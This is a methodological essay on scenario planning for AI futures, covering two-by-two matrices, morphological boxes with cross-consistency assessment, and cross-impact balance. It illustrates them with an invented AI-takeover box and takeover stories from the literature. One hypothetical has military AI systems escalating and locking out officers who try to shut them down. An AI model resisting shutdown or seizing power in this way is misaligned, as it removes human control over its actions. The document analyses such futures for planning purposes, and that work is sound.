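It helps to name each quadrant, because a good name lets people refer to a whole future in two words. Wack later called his 1972 set of scenarios clumsy, partly because they had no proper names.

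| | One developer leads | Several developers are level |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden takeoff** | Runaway Lead | Scramble |
| **Gradual takeoff** | Long Monopoly | Crowded Field |

**Writing the path into each quadrant.** The path is a chain of causes from the present to the quadrant. In Runaway Lead, training becomes so expensive that only one developer can afford it, and its system then speeds up the developer's own research. The government has months to act and only one company to deal with. In Scramble, a cheap new technique gives a dozen developers the same jump in capability in the same year, so an agreement with any one of them achieves little. In Long Monopoly, export controls on chips keep rivals behind for a decade, and the country gradually comes to depend on a single foreign supplier. In Crowded Field, capable systems become ordinary products, and ministries and companies hand over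 one task after another without ever making a large decision.

If the team cannot write a believable path into a quadrant, the two values that define it may be incompatible. The team should also ask what each important actor would want to do in that quadrant, as Wack's group did with Iran and Saudi Arabia.

A useful early sign appears on the way to one quadrant but not its neighbour. "AI systems keep improving" is useless because it fits all four. If the largest developer's share of computing power rises every year, the world is probably moving towards one of the concentrated quadrants. If freely available models match the best private ones, it is probably moving away from them. For takeoff speed, the team could track whether AI research accelerates as AI systems do more of it.

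### Where the takeover stories fall

Clarke and Martin compared takeover stories in a table that records how many AI systems take over. The stories fit this matrix less neatly because it records how many developers are in the lead. One developer could supply thousands of systems, which could go wrong in thousands of different places.

"Flash economy", with its sudden jump by several systems, fits well in Scramble. "Production Web", with its many AI-run companies, fits in Crowded Field. The other stories are harder to place:

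- "Brain-in-a-box" looks like the obvious case of Runaway Lead. But its developer might have been level with several others until the day its system jumped. Under the team's definition, that version starts in Scramble and ends in Runaway Lead.
- "Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage" begins in Crowded Field and ends in Long Monopoly, because one system slowly outgrows its rivals.
- Both parts of "What failure looks like" and "Another (outer) alignment failure story" could occur in Crowded Field or in Long Monopoly, depending on whether their many systems come from many developers or from one.

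The straddling could mislead the government in the example. If it saw many AI products in use and concluded that it was in Crowded Field, it might rely on being able to switch suppliers. But if all the products ran on one company's model, a single flaw could affect them all at once, and switching would not help.

### What two axes leave out

With nine variables, a team can choose its two axes in

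9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36

different ways. Two teams could agree completely on the list and still publish matrices with no axis in common.

The nine variables have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Fixing two variables leaves seven free, so each quadrant contains 2⁷ = 128 combinations. In half of those in Runaway Lead, the AI systems do what people intended and the main danger is whoever owns them, while in the other 64 the systems pursue goals of their own. The government would need different precautions for each situation, but the matrix has only one story for both. Since each story describes one combination, the four stories cover less than 1 percent of the 512.

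Correlated axes are another problem. A sudden takeoff would tend to favour concentration, since a lead of a few months could become decisive, while a gradual one would give rivals time to catch up. Suppose that the two ends of each axis are equally likely, and that the axes agree 80 percent of the time, meaning that a sudden takeoff goes with one leader or a gradual one with several. Let *p* be the probability of Runaway Lead. Sudden takeoff has a total probability of 0.5, so Scramble has 0.5 − *p*. One-leader futures also total 0.5, so Long Monopoly has 0.5 − *p* too, which leaves *p* for Crowded Field. The axes agree in Runaway Lead and Crowded Field, so

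*p* + *p* = 0.8, and *p* = 0.4

| | One developer leads | Several developers are level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudden takeoff** | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| **Gradual takeoff** | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Independent axes would give each quadrant a probability of 25 percent, and four boxes of equal size suggest the same. A government that divided its effort equally would devote half of it to futures with a combined probability of 20 percent. This might be sensible, because an unlikely future can be dangerous enough to deserve the effort, but the team should make that choice knowingly, by estimating how far the axes agree before it draws the boxes. If the agreement approaches 100 percent, the two axes are effectively one, and the team should replace one of them.

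### Two published AI tables

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is a true two-by-two. It crosses AI advancement (exponential or incremental) with the readiness of the workforce (widespread or limited) and describes the world of 2030:

- **Supercharged Progress** combines exponential AI with a ready workforce. Many occupations disappear, new ones grow fast, and global economic growth nears double digits.
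- **The Age of Displacement** combines exponential AI with an unready workforce. Companies automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment jumps.
- **Co-Pilot Economy** combines incremental AI with a ready workforce. Most industries use AI to assist people and do not replace them on a large scale.
- **Stalled Progress** combines incremental AI with an unready workforce. A few companies and regions gain, and the rest fall behind.

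The Forum's reasons for these axes come largely from business leaders. In its survey of chief strategy officers, 72 percent named the commercialisation of AI and other emerging technologies among the trends with the most impact, while 24 percent named talent shortages and workforce change. Given that gap, another variable may have deserved the second axis. Workforce readiness is still a sensible choice for a single company, which can train its own staff but must accept the national labour market as it is. A government has much more influence over readiness, so it should treat training as a policy to test.

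The axes are probably correlated. Schools and training programmes change slowly, so the faster AI improves, the harder it is for workers to keep up. This makes The Age of Displacement more likely than Supercharged Progress, although the matrix gives them equal space. Wilkinson and Kupers warn against sets of scenarios that contain a good future and a bad one, because "there is nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell". To its credit, the Forum includes problems even in its most optimistic scenario, Supercharged Progress, where wages fall across most sectors and safety nets struggle to cope.

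The early indicators are the weakest part of the Forum's work, because a company using them would struggle to tell which quadrant it was approaching. The Forum lists eight, most with a current value, such as global unemployment at 5 percent and 23 percent of businesses scaling up AI agents. It gives no current value for AI skills, the indicator closest to the readiness axis, because no standard global measure exists. For AI capability, it uses the average score of the top five models on a test of questions that combine text and images. That average was already 84.2 out of 100, so it could rise by at most 15.8 points however quickly AI advanced.

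In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) also use two variables, but one has four values, which produces eight scenarios. They reviewed published work, drafted scenarios, and tested and revised them through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

| | Empowers the United States | Empowers US adversaries | Disempowers both | AGI development halts |
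|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues chose centralisation because their interviewees regularly called it an important cause of geopolitical outcomes, and because governments can influence it. High training costs and export controls on chips favour centralisation. An unexpected breakthrough that made training cheap, or developers letting others copy their models, would work against it. The experts resisted reducing the other axis to America winning or losing, so the team used four outcomes. It considered a fifth, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain relative to the rest of the world, but merged it into the two outcomes in which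 one side gains more.

In a standard matrix, both axes are causes and the stories describe the results, but here one axis is already a result. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the axes "are not fully independent", since centralisation affects who gains power and geopolitical decisions affect centralisation. Their table is a good checklist of outcomes to explain, and they discuss the assumptions each scenario requires. It is less useful for working out which scenario the world is in as events unfold, because nobody can observe the outcome until it happens.

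The halt column shows how hard such outcomes are to define. Pavel and colleagues define a halt as having no effect on geopolitics, because AGI never appears. Yet the centralised version of the halt is a war, so the race to build AGI can greatly affect geopolitics even if nobody succeeds.

The column in which both sides lose power is the most relevant to AI takeover. "The AGI Coup", the nearest thing to a takeover in the table, appears only where one actor leads. Most of the stories that Clarke and Martin collected involve many systems, and a story such as "Production Web" would fall in the same cell, "The Wild Frontier", as futures in which non-state groups grow powerful. Pavel and colleagues do not claim to cover every future. They chose extreme outcomes over probable ones, so planners have no reason to treat the eight cells as equally likely.

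### Whether four stories are enough

Rafael Ramírez and Angela Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, distinguish between using the matrix as a grid and as a set of frames. A team using it as a grid treats the axes as real, separate forces and expects the future to fall somewhere on the grid. A team using it as frames wants four different ways of seeing its present situation, and judges each story by whether it helps people notice something they had missed.

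The distinction affects how much the faults described above matter. Correlated axes seriously damage a grid because they make it misrepresent where the future is likely to fall. They do less harm to frames, since an improbable story can still expose a bad assumption, as the "three miracles" scenario did at Shell. But frames don't support claims that the four quadrants cover the possibilities, or that tracking a few indicators will show which one is coming. A team that wants to make those claims needs well-defined and reasonably independent axes.

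The best argument for the matrix is that four stories are easy to remember and discuss, and Shell's experience gives this some support. Shell's planners began with sets of six or seven scenarios, and Wack later wrote that "six are far too many". By the mid-1970s they usually wrote three, but managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 they normally wrote two, which Wilkinson and Kupers say made the scenarios easier to use and recall. These are one company's impressions, and they favour two stories at least as much as four. Scenario planning is popular, with 65 percent of companies in a survey by the consulting firm Bain expecting to use it in 2011, but only experiments could show whether it improves their judgement.

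People can remember only so many stories, which is a reason to present only a few, but the team can still consider more than two variables when choosing them. It could examine many combinations first, select four that differ in ways that matter to the decision, and then use two axes to explain them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* similarly presents its scenarios on two axes but builds them from a larger set of factors.

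## Building a morphological box and removing inconsistent combinations

A two-by-two matrix leaves out most of a team's variables. A morphological box keeps them, but even a modest box contains more combinations than a team would want to review one by one. Cross-consistency assessment makes the work manageable because the team judges pairs of values, and the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations.

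### Counting combinations and pairs

Suppose that a box has *N* variables with *v*₁, *v*₂, … *v*ₙ values. The number of combinations is the product of these counts:

combinations = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ

Any two variables *i* and *j* have *v*ᵢ × *v*ⱼ pairs of values between them. The number of pair judgements is the sum of these products over every pair of variables:

pair judgements = Σ *v*ᵢ × *v*ⱼ, for all *i* < *j*

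A quicker way to compute the sum is to square the total of the value counts, subtract the square of each count, and halve the result.

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, works out both numbers for boxes in which every variable has four values:

| Variables | Pair judgements | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 160 | 1,024 |
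| 7 | 336 | 16,384 |
| 9 | 576 | 262,144 |

If each variable has four values, going from five variables to nine multiplies the number of combinations by 256 but the number of pairs to judge by only 3.6. With three variables, judging pairs saves little work, and a team might as well read all 64 combinations.

A rule of thumb limits a workshop to seven experts, seven variables and seven values per variable. A box at that limit has 7⁷ = 823,543 combinations and requires 1,029 pair judgements (21 pairs of variables × 49 pairs of values). At a minute each, the judgements would take about 17 hours, and disputed pairs can take far longer. To save time, Ritchey first asks whether two variables directly constrain each other. If no value of one would rule out any value of the other, the team leaves that block of pairs blank.

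### An invented takeover box

The following box is invented for illustration, and no published study uses it. It describes ways in which an AI takeover might happen.

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Speed | abrupt, gradual |
| Systems | one, many coordinated, many uncoordinated |
| Route | force, gradual delegation by people, capture of institutions |
| Warnings | none, ignored, acted on |
| Intent | strategic, no unified plan |

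The labels need definitions before anybody can judge a pair:

- Speed is how long control takes to pass to the AI systems: weeks if abrupt, years if gradual.
- Coordinated systems follow a common plan for gaining power.
- Capture means that AI systems come to control bodies such as courts, ministries and central banks, which carry on under their old names.
- Warnings count as acted on if people responded to an early accident, though not well enough to prevent the takeover.
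- Intent is strategic if at least one system deliberately seeks power. "No unified plan" means that no system does, and people lose control through the sum of many separate actions.

The number of combinations is

2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108

The value counts add up to 13, and their squares add up to 4 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 4 = 35, so the number of pair judgements is

(13² − 35) ÷ 2 = 67

### Logical, empirical and normative constraints

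Ritchey distinguishes three kinds of reason for excluding a pair. One is a logical constraint, which follows from the meaning of the words alone. For example, a policy for only the largest cities cannot also be a policy for everyone.

An empirical constraint depends on what people know about the world, so it can stop holding as that knowledge changes. In a project at an earthquake research centre in Kobe, Ritchey's group crossed types of natural hazard with types of protection. It excluded the pairing of earthquakes with prevention, because nobody can prevent earthquakes yet, but kept the pairing of earthquakes with damage reduction through better building.

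A normative constraint excludes a possible combination because the team thinks it should not happen. For example, Swedish fire chiefs agreed that the country could give nearly every rescue service specialised equipment for chemical accidents, but they excluded supplying it without training because that would waste expensive equipment.

Normative constraints belong in a box of policies, where the team is choosing what to do. They do harm in a box of possible futures, because disapproving of a future does not make it less likely. For example, an official might want to drop every combination in which people acted on the warnings and lost control anyway, because such stories would discourage regulators, and might call those futures unrealistic. Ritchey (2009), in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis*, asks teams to use normative constraints with great care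 and to label them clearly, which would make it plain that the official's objection is normative.

The takeover box has four exclusions, none of them normative. For each one, the last column gives the number of combinations that would remain if the team lifted only that exclusion.

| Excluded pair | Kind | Reason | Total if lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, gradual delegation | Logical | A transfer of control cannot take both weeks and years | 66 |
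| No unified plan, many coordinated systems | Logical | Coordinated systems have a common plan by definition | 63 |
| No unified plan, one system | Empirical | A single system would need a plan to prevail over everybody else | 63 |
| No unified plan, force | Empirical | Defeating armies and police forces takes planning | 60 |

Each excluded pair appears in 18 combinations, which would make 72 in all. But 18 combinations contain two excluded pairs, so the team removes

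72 − 18 = 54

and 54 remain. The two logical exclusions alone would leave 75. The other 21 combinations disappear because of two beliefs about how the world works, and those are the exclusions that deserve most of the argument.

Even a logical exclusion depends on the definitions. If "speed" meant takeoff speed, "abrupt" and "gradual delegation" would no longer contradict each other. People might spend ten years handing tasks to fairly weak systems, and then a sudden jump in capability could put those systems in control. Ritchey calls the assessment a "garbage detector" because group members often discover, when they try to judge a pair, that they understand a word differently. When that happens, the team should agree on a definition and judge the affected pairs again.

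### The case against excluding force without a plan

Excluding the combination of force and no unified plan sounds reasonable. Most successful coups and invasions have had planners, and a machine that attacked people for no larger purpose would probably lose.

But force can also escalate. Imagine that several countries have put AI systems in charge of air defence, cyber operations and ammunition supply. After a false alarm, each system protects its own forces and strikes whatever threatens them, as its operators trained it to do. Each strike gives the other systems a reason to respond. When officers try to switch a system off, it treats them as a threat to its mission and locks them out. After a few weeks, no government commands its own weapons, even though none of the systems wants to rule. This counts as a takeover because AI systems hold decisive power against human wishes.

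The story requires armed forces to depend heavily on AI, and the box has no variable for that. The exclusion therefore depends on the unstated assumption that people keep control of most weapons until some system plans to take them. A team might believe this about 2026, but it would be rash to believe it about every year in which a takeover could occur.

The exclusion should go. Lifting it restores only the combinations with many uncoordinated systems, because other exclusions still cover one system and coordinated systems. With two speeds and three values for warnings, it restores

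2 × 3 = 6

combinations, which raises the total from 54 to 60. Six more combinations cost little to read, and they call for different precautions. A defence ministry worried about a scheming machine would look for deception. To prevent an escalation that nobody planned, it would limit what its systems may do without a human order.

Excluding a single system without a plan is also questionable. If a whole government came to rely on one model for its decisions, that model might end up in charge without seeking power. Excluding coordinated systems without a plan is sound as long as the definition is kept.

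### Inconsistencies that pairs cannot catch

A combination can be impossible even though every pair of values in it is consistent. One example is an abrupt takeover by many uncoordinated systems through the capture of institutions.

- An abrupt capture is possible. One system that had quietly gained access to the payment system, the police and the state broadcaster could take all of them over in a week.
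- Many uncoordinated systems could capture institutions. Over twenty years, one might come to run the tax office and another the courts.
- Many uncoordinated systems could take over abruptly if several of them used force in the same month.

The three values do not form a plausible scenario together. Institutions check one another, so a parliament can overrule a captured ministry and a court can overrule a captured parliament. Controlling them quickly therefore requires capturing enough of them at about the same time, which systems that do not coordinate could do only by an extraordinary coincidence. This is an empirical judgement, and a plausible scenario might still overturn it, perhaps one in which every ministry installs the same faulty update on the same day.

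Six combinations contain this triple, because intent has two values and warnings have three. Removing these six reduces the total from 54 to 48 under the original four exclusions, or from 60 to 54 if the team has already restored the combinations with force but no plan. The original four exclusions alone also leave 54 combinations, but the two sets contain different futures, so a team should report its list of exclusions along with the count.

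A team that can mark only pairs might try to remove the triple by excluding one of its pairs, but this would also delete good combinations. With the original exclusions, forbidding every abrupt capture would leave 42 combinations instead of 48, as would forbidding every capture by uncoordinated systems. Forbidding abrupt takeovers by uncoordinated systems would leave 45.

Checking every triple in advance is no answer either. The takeover box has 171 possible triples, more than its 108 combinations. The better order is to use pairs first and then read the survivors whole. Warnings can wait, which makes the list short enough for one table:

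| | Abrupt force | Abrupt capture | Gradual force | Gradual delegation | Gradual capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One system, strategic** | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| **Many coordinated, strategic** | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| **Many uncoordinated, strategic** | Kept | Triple | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| **Many uncoordinated, no unified plan** | Disputed | Triple | Disputed | Kept | Kept |

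Sixteen cells remain, and pairing each with each of the three values for warnings gives 48 combinations. The two disputed cells are the ones with force but no plan.

No cell marked "kept" combines an abrupt takeover with the absence of a plan, so somebody may propose to exclude that pair too. This would change nothing now, but if the team later restored the disputed cells, the extra exclusion would still block the abrupt one. The machine war that started with a false alarm would then stay out of the set without anyone having argued against it. Ritchey warns beginners about this mistake. Two variables may constrain each other only through a third, and a team that also adds a direct constraint can rule out legitimate combinations. Before the group assesses each block of pairs, he has it ask whether the two variables are directly connected.

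The order of events is harder to handle, because a combination leaves it out. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that generates chains of events and applies rules to the whole chain. Its running example is a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, in which a united cartel imposes an embargo and later splits. Each event is possible when it happens, but the result is inconsistent because a divided cartel is then enforcing an embargo. A rule that an embargo in force always requires a united cartel prevents this.

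In a trial, they gave the program the relations among six countries as of January 2021 and allowed up to five events. It produced eight scenarios, which included all three wars that broke out among those countries in the next five years. The rules were written after those wars, so hindsight may have shaped them. Still, a chain can represent sequences that the takeover box cannot, such as ten years of delegation followed by an abrupt seizure of power.

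### The warnings variable

The three values for warnings account for 30 of the 67 pair judgements, and none of these leads to an exclusion. An abrupt takeover can follow warnings that people ignored, and a gradual one can happen even though people acted on the warnings. Because the variable excludes nothing, it only triples the number of combinations. Without it, the box would have 36 combinations and 37 pair judgements, and the original exclusions would leave 18 combinations instead of 54.

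The warnings variable may well still deserve a place, because a government would plan very differently for a takeover without any warning than for one in which its first response failed. But having 54 combinations instead of 18 does not make the analysis three times as thorough. A sensible team would choose its scenarios from the 18 and then ask how each would go with no warnings, with warnings that people ignored, and with warnings that led to action.

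### How far a box should shrink

Ritchey wrote in 2009 that the assessment can reduce a typical box "by up to 90 or even 99%". He gave a similar range in a 2015 article, with 1 to 10 percent of combinations remaining in most boxes, and repeated the 2009 figures in 2022. These figures come from his own experience with the method. The four exclusions in the takeover box remove only half of its combinations, a small reduction by comparison.

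Much of the difference comes from the number of variables. A combination of five values contains 10 pairs, and it survives only if all 10 are acceptable. Suppose that a team excludes a tenth of all pairs, scattered at random. The share of combinations that survives is then about

- 0.9¹⁰ = 35 percent with five variables
- 0.9²¹ = 11 percent with seven variables
- 0.9⁴⁵ = 1 percent with ten variables.

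This is only a rough guide because real exclusions tend to cluster, but it shows that excluding a small share of pairs can remove a very large share of the combinations when a box is big. In the takeover box, the team excluded 4 of 67 pairs, or 6 percent. By this estimate, about 54 percent of the combinations would remain, which is close to the actual 50 percent.

The share of combinations removed also depends on the subject. Ritchey notes that boxes about the distant future often keep a large share of their combinations, because nobody can confidently rule much out. A box about AI takeover should usually keep a large share too. If a team removes 99 percent of the combinations, it should check whether it knows enough to justify so many exclusions. Treating 90 percent as a target would be worse, since the easiest way to reach it is to call unfamiliar combinations impossible.

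### Who should judge, and how to record disagreement

No single specialist can judge the takeover box. An AI researcher may know whether separate systems could coordinate unnoticed but have no particular insight into how fast a court system could fall under outside control. Because people who have read the same stories tend to rule out the same possibilities, the group needs someone who has worked in government, someone who knows how armed forces use automation, and at least one person who thinks a takeover is unlikely.

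Ritchey insists on an outside facilitator with no stake in the problem. The facilitator puts each pair to the group as a question, such as "If many systems act without a common plan, could they take power by force?", and checks that everybody understands it the same way before they answer. Ritchey keeps senior managers out of the sessions because they tend to dominate. When a pair depends on a decision only those managers can make, the group marks it and sends it to them.

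He uses three marks: one for pairs that fit well, one for pairs that are possible but unlikely or awkward, and an X for impossible pairs. A team can add others, such as a "wild card" for a pair that new technology might make possible. Finer scales imply more knowledge than the team has.

Averaging the experts' scores is a poor way to settle disputes. Suppose that six experts rate a pair from 0 (inconsistent) to 3 (highly consistent), and the team keeps pairs that score at least 2. If three of them give 0 and three give 3, the average is

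(3 × 0 + 3 × 3) ÷ 6 = 1.5

and the pair disappears, although half of the group saw no problem with it. Voting has the same fault. An exclusion claims that two values cannot occur together, so one believable story in which they do is enough to refute it, whoever tells the story. The experts should write down their scores separately before they talk, and those who gave a high score should then describe the future they have in mind. If the others cannot say why it would fail, the pair stays.

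When the disagreement persists, the team should keep the pair, mark it as disputed, and record who objected and why. It can then count the remaining combinations twice, once with the disputed pairs and once without. In the takeover box, six combinations depend on the dispute about force without a plan, and a reader who agrees with the sceptics can remove those six. Ritchey tells teams to write down during the session why they kept or excluded each pair, because people forget their reasons and clients ask for them.

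### How the technosphere study lost a surprising future

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu ran an unusually well-documented assessment with help from a language model. Their aim was to guess what traces of technology astronomers might detect on other planets, and they used the next thousand years of human history as a guide. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), they built two boxes. One had three variables for society:

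- economy: scarcity or non-scarcity
- politics: rule by one, by few, by all or by none
- social structure: hierarchical or distributed.

This box has 16 combinations and 20 pairs. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote short arguments for and against the consistency of each pair, and each pair received a score from 0 to 3. The researchers then reviewed and corrected Claude's work and made the decisions themselves. They kept pairs that scored 2 or 3, which excluded 8 of the 20 pairs and left 3 combinations.

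The other box described technology, with five variables, 360 combinations and 113 pairs. Here the researchers kept only pairs with a score of 3, which excluded 50 pairs and left 11 combinations. Joining the two boxes gave 3 × 11 = 33 futures. They then compared the society and technology in each future as wholes, by their underlying myths and metaphors, and found the two compatible in 16 futures. Merging similar futures left a final set of 10, out of 5,760 possible combinations.

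The change of cut-off is hard to defend. A score of 2 meant "moderate consistency", which was good enough for the society box but not for the technology box. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that a smaller set would make the later analysis easier. That is a good reason for writing up fewer scenarios, but not for calling a moderately consistent pair inconsistent.

The losses in the society box are more troubling. Every future with "rule by none" disappeared. People lived without any global political order for most of their history, so it takes some confidence to rule out its absence in a thousand years' time. The three surviving societies were:

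- scarcity, rule by one, hierarchy
- scarcity, rule by few, hierarchy
- non-scarcity, rule by all, distributed power.

Among the combinations that remain, plenty occurs only with democracy, so the set contains no wealthy society ruled by a dictator or a small elite. Yet a ruler whose machines did all the work would no longer need the people's cooperation, and could feed everyone without letting them vote. Anyone who worries about AI and the concentration of power would want the set to include that future.

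Empirical exclusions are prone to removing surprising futures because they rest on experience of which conditions usually occur together, and a surprising future breaks those patterns. The more transformative the technology, the weaker the evidence from past patterns. Ritchey advises teams to keep an open mind about combinations that look impossible or "just plain weird" at first. It would be more helpful to require teams to write down, for each empirical exclusion, what would have to change for the pair to become possible. Force without a plan, for example, would become possible if armies came to rely on AI systems that can act without orders. If that change is plausible within the study period, the pair should stay in the box, marked as a wild card if necessary.

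A team can also check the box against known cases. The present-day world remained in both technosphere boxes after the exclusions, as it should, because a combination that already exists cannot be inconsistent. A takeover box has no real cases, but a team can test it against published stories. "Brain-in-a-box" fits an abrupt takeover by one strategic system through force. "Production Web" fits a gradual takeover by many uncoordinated systems, through delegation and without a unified plan. "Flash economy" doesn't fit any listed route well, because its systems gain control by producing and trading, which is neither force nor gradual delegation, and not quite the capture of institutions. The problem is in the list of routes rather than the exclusions. Adding economic displacement as a fourth route would raise the total from 108 to 144 combinations.

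### Tests of language models as assistants

Haqq-Misra and colleagues report that Claude saved them significant time and made some errors, but they don't quantify either. The most useful test would give the same box to a language model and a panel of experts and compare which combinations each excludes. Work from 2025 and 2026 comes close to this test in several ways.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, went furthest in handing this work to a model. They used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to simulate five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts chose 15 variables with three values each, debated every item, and scored how strongly each value supports or hinders the others. Cross-impact balance uses these scores as its input. The model recorded its confidence in each score from 1 to 5 and noted dissent before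 each agreed result. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the reasons for any score, which few human workshops allow. But Ross and Ross do not compare the scores with those of real experts. Five characters played by one model share its training and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Ross and Ross mention using several models as a possible alternative.

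Other studies did compare models with people, on related judgements in other fields. *PHMForge* (2026), a test of AI agents on industrial maintenance, had Claude Sonnet 4 rate 30 maintenance scenarios on the same four-point scales as human specialists. Agreement was 0.61 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It was lowest for realism, at 0.55, and the model systematically rated the scenarios as more realistic than the specialists did. Scoring a pair's consistency is similar to judging its realism, so a model with this bias would probably keep too many pairs.

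Such a bias matters more when the cut-off is fixed. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), language models and crop scientists rated advice for rice farmers on a seven-point scale. The models' average scores were 1.42 to 2.27 points higher than the scientists' on every criterion, although the two groups largely agreed on which advice was better. If this carried over to pairs of values, a team could trust a model to rank the pairs from most to least doubtful, but not to apply a rule such as "keep every pair rated 2 or higher". The model that had written the advice was the weakest judge. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to let the same model propose a box and assess it.

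Using several models helps somewhat. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) had three models judge analogies and blends of ideas, and one of the researchers rated 60 of the items without seeing the models' verdicts. The researcher agreed with the majority of the models on 66 percent of 150 judgements. Agreement was 75 percent on the 96 judgements where the models were unanimous, which implies about 50 percent on the other 54. A split between models is therefore a good sign that people should discuss a pair, but the researcher still disagreed with a quarter of the unanimous verdicts.

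When the subject is AI futures, a language model's knowledge may also be out of date. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025) used language models instead of experts in a Delphi study, a survey in which a panel answers over several rounds, to explore the future of generative AI. The paper lists the models' knowledge cutoffs among the main limitations, along with bias and sensitivity to the starting conditions. A model whose training data ends before a recent incident could label a pair of values impossible after it has already occurred.

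It is therefore better to use a language model to argue for excluded pairs than to judge which pairs are consistent. The experts score the pairs first, so that the model's output cannot anchor them. The model then gets only the pairs they excluded, and writes the most believable story it can in which both values hold. Its tendency to rate things as realistic makes it worse at judging pairs but is useful for this task. For the takeover box, the experts would read four short stories. They restore a pair if they find its story credible, and otherwise write down where it fails.

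## Checking whether a combination would sustain itself

The values in a combination can be compatible and still cause one another to change. Suppose that AI developers are in an intense race, spend little on safety and have had no serious incident. No two of these values exclude each other, so the combination passes a cross-consistency assessment. But racing with little safety work makes a serious incident more likely, so the combination probably won't last.

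The pair check misses this because, as Ritchey defines it, it tests only whether two values can coexist, not which one influences the other. It also tests pairs one at a time, whereas the race and the accident record affect a safety budget together.

### How cross-impact balance works

In 1968 Gordon and Hayward introduced cross-impact analysis, in which experts score how the main variables of a system affect one another. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed a version called cross-impact balance in 2001 and described it in detail in 2006. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the mathematics of cross-impact balance.

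The experts take one value at a time. For example, they ask whether knowing only that the race was intense would suggest that safety spending was low or that it was not. They give a positive score if the first value promotes the second, a negative score if it hinders the second, and zero if it has no direct influence, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. Because influence can differ in each direction, every pair of values needs two scores, twice as many judgements as a pair check.

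Let *z*ᵢ be the value that a combination contains for variable *i*, and let *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*) be the score for its influence on value *l* of variable *j*. The total support for value *l* is

θⱼ(*l*) = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*), for all *i* ≠ *j*

The combination is consistent if, for every variable *j* and every value *l*,

θⱼ(*z*ⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(*l*)

A combination is consistent if each chosen value has at least as much support from the other chosen values as any alternative to it would have. A tie counts as consistent.

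### A worked example

The example has three variables with two values each: the race between developers (intense or restrained), safety spending (low or high), and whether there is a serious incident (no or yes). The scores are invented. Each row shows how much one value supports the value at the top of each column, and the opposite of that column's value always gets the opposite score, so if low spending gives +1 to an intense race, it gives −1 to a restrained one.

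| Influence of | on intense race | on low spending | on no incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense race | | +2 | −1 |
| Restrained race | | −2 | +1 |
| Low spending | +1 | | −2 |
| High spending | −2 | | +2 |
| No incident | +1 | +1 | |
| Serious incident | −2 | −3 | |

The next table adds up the scores for each of the eight combinations. A negative total means that the opposite value has more support.

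| Race | Spending | Incident | Support for intense race | Support for low spending | Support for no incident | Under pressure to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense | Low | No | +2 | +3 | −3 | Incident |
| Intense | Low | Yes | −1 | −1 | −3 | Race, spending |
| Intense | High | No | −1 | +3 | +1 | Race, spending |
| Intense | High | Yes | −4 | −1 | +1 | Race, incident |
| Restrained | Low | No | +2 | −1 | −1 | All three |
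| Restrained | Low | Yes | −1 | −5 | −1 | Spending |
| **Restrained** | **High** | **No** | **−1** | **−1** | **+3** | **None** |
| Restrained | High | Yes | −4 | −5 | +3 | Incident |

Only one combination is stable: a restrained race, high spending and no incident.

The same scores show how the world might get there. Weimer-Jehle calls this procedure succession: change every value that has less support than its alternative, add up the scores again, and repeat. Starting from an intense race, low spending and no incident, it goes as follows:

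1. The race and the lack of incidents both favour low spending (2 + 1 = +3), and low spending and the lack of incidents favour the race (1 + 1 = +2). But support for "no incident" is −1 − 2 = −3, so an incident happens.
2. The incident reduces support for an intense race to 1 − 2 = −1 and for low spending to 2 − 3 = −1. Developers slow down and spend more.
3. With a restrained race and high spending, support for "no incident" is 1 + 2 = +3. The incident ends and nothing similar follows.
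4. Every value now has the most support, so nothing changes any further.

These steps have no dates, and their order can matter. Weimer-Jehle describes several rules for choosing which values change first. The consistent combinations are the same under every rule, but the routes to them can differ. Suppose there is an intense race with high spending and no incident, and both the race and the spending are under pressure to fall. If the race cools first, the world moves straight to the stable combination. If developers cut spending first, the world moves to the start of the path above, and an incident follows. A government would care a great deal about that difference, which a list of stable combinations doesn't show.

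### When one score changes the answer

The stable combination depends on the score of −2, which assumes that high safety spending restrains the race. That assumption might be wrong, since a company that spends heavily on safety may feel free to go faster. If the score is 0 instead, then with a restrained race, high spending and no incident, the total for an intense race is 0 + 1 = +1, and the race resumes.

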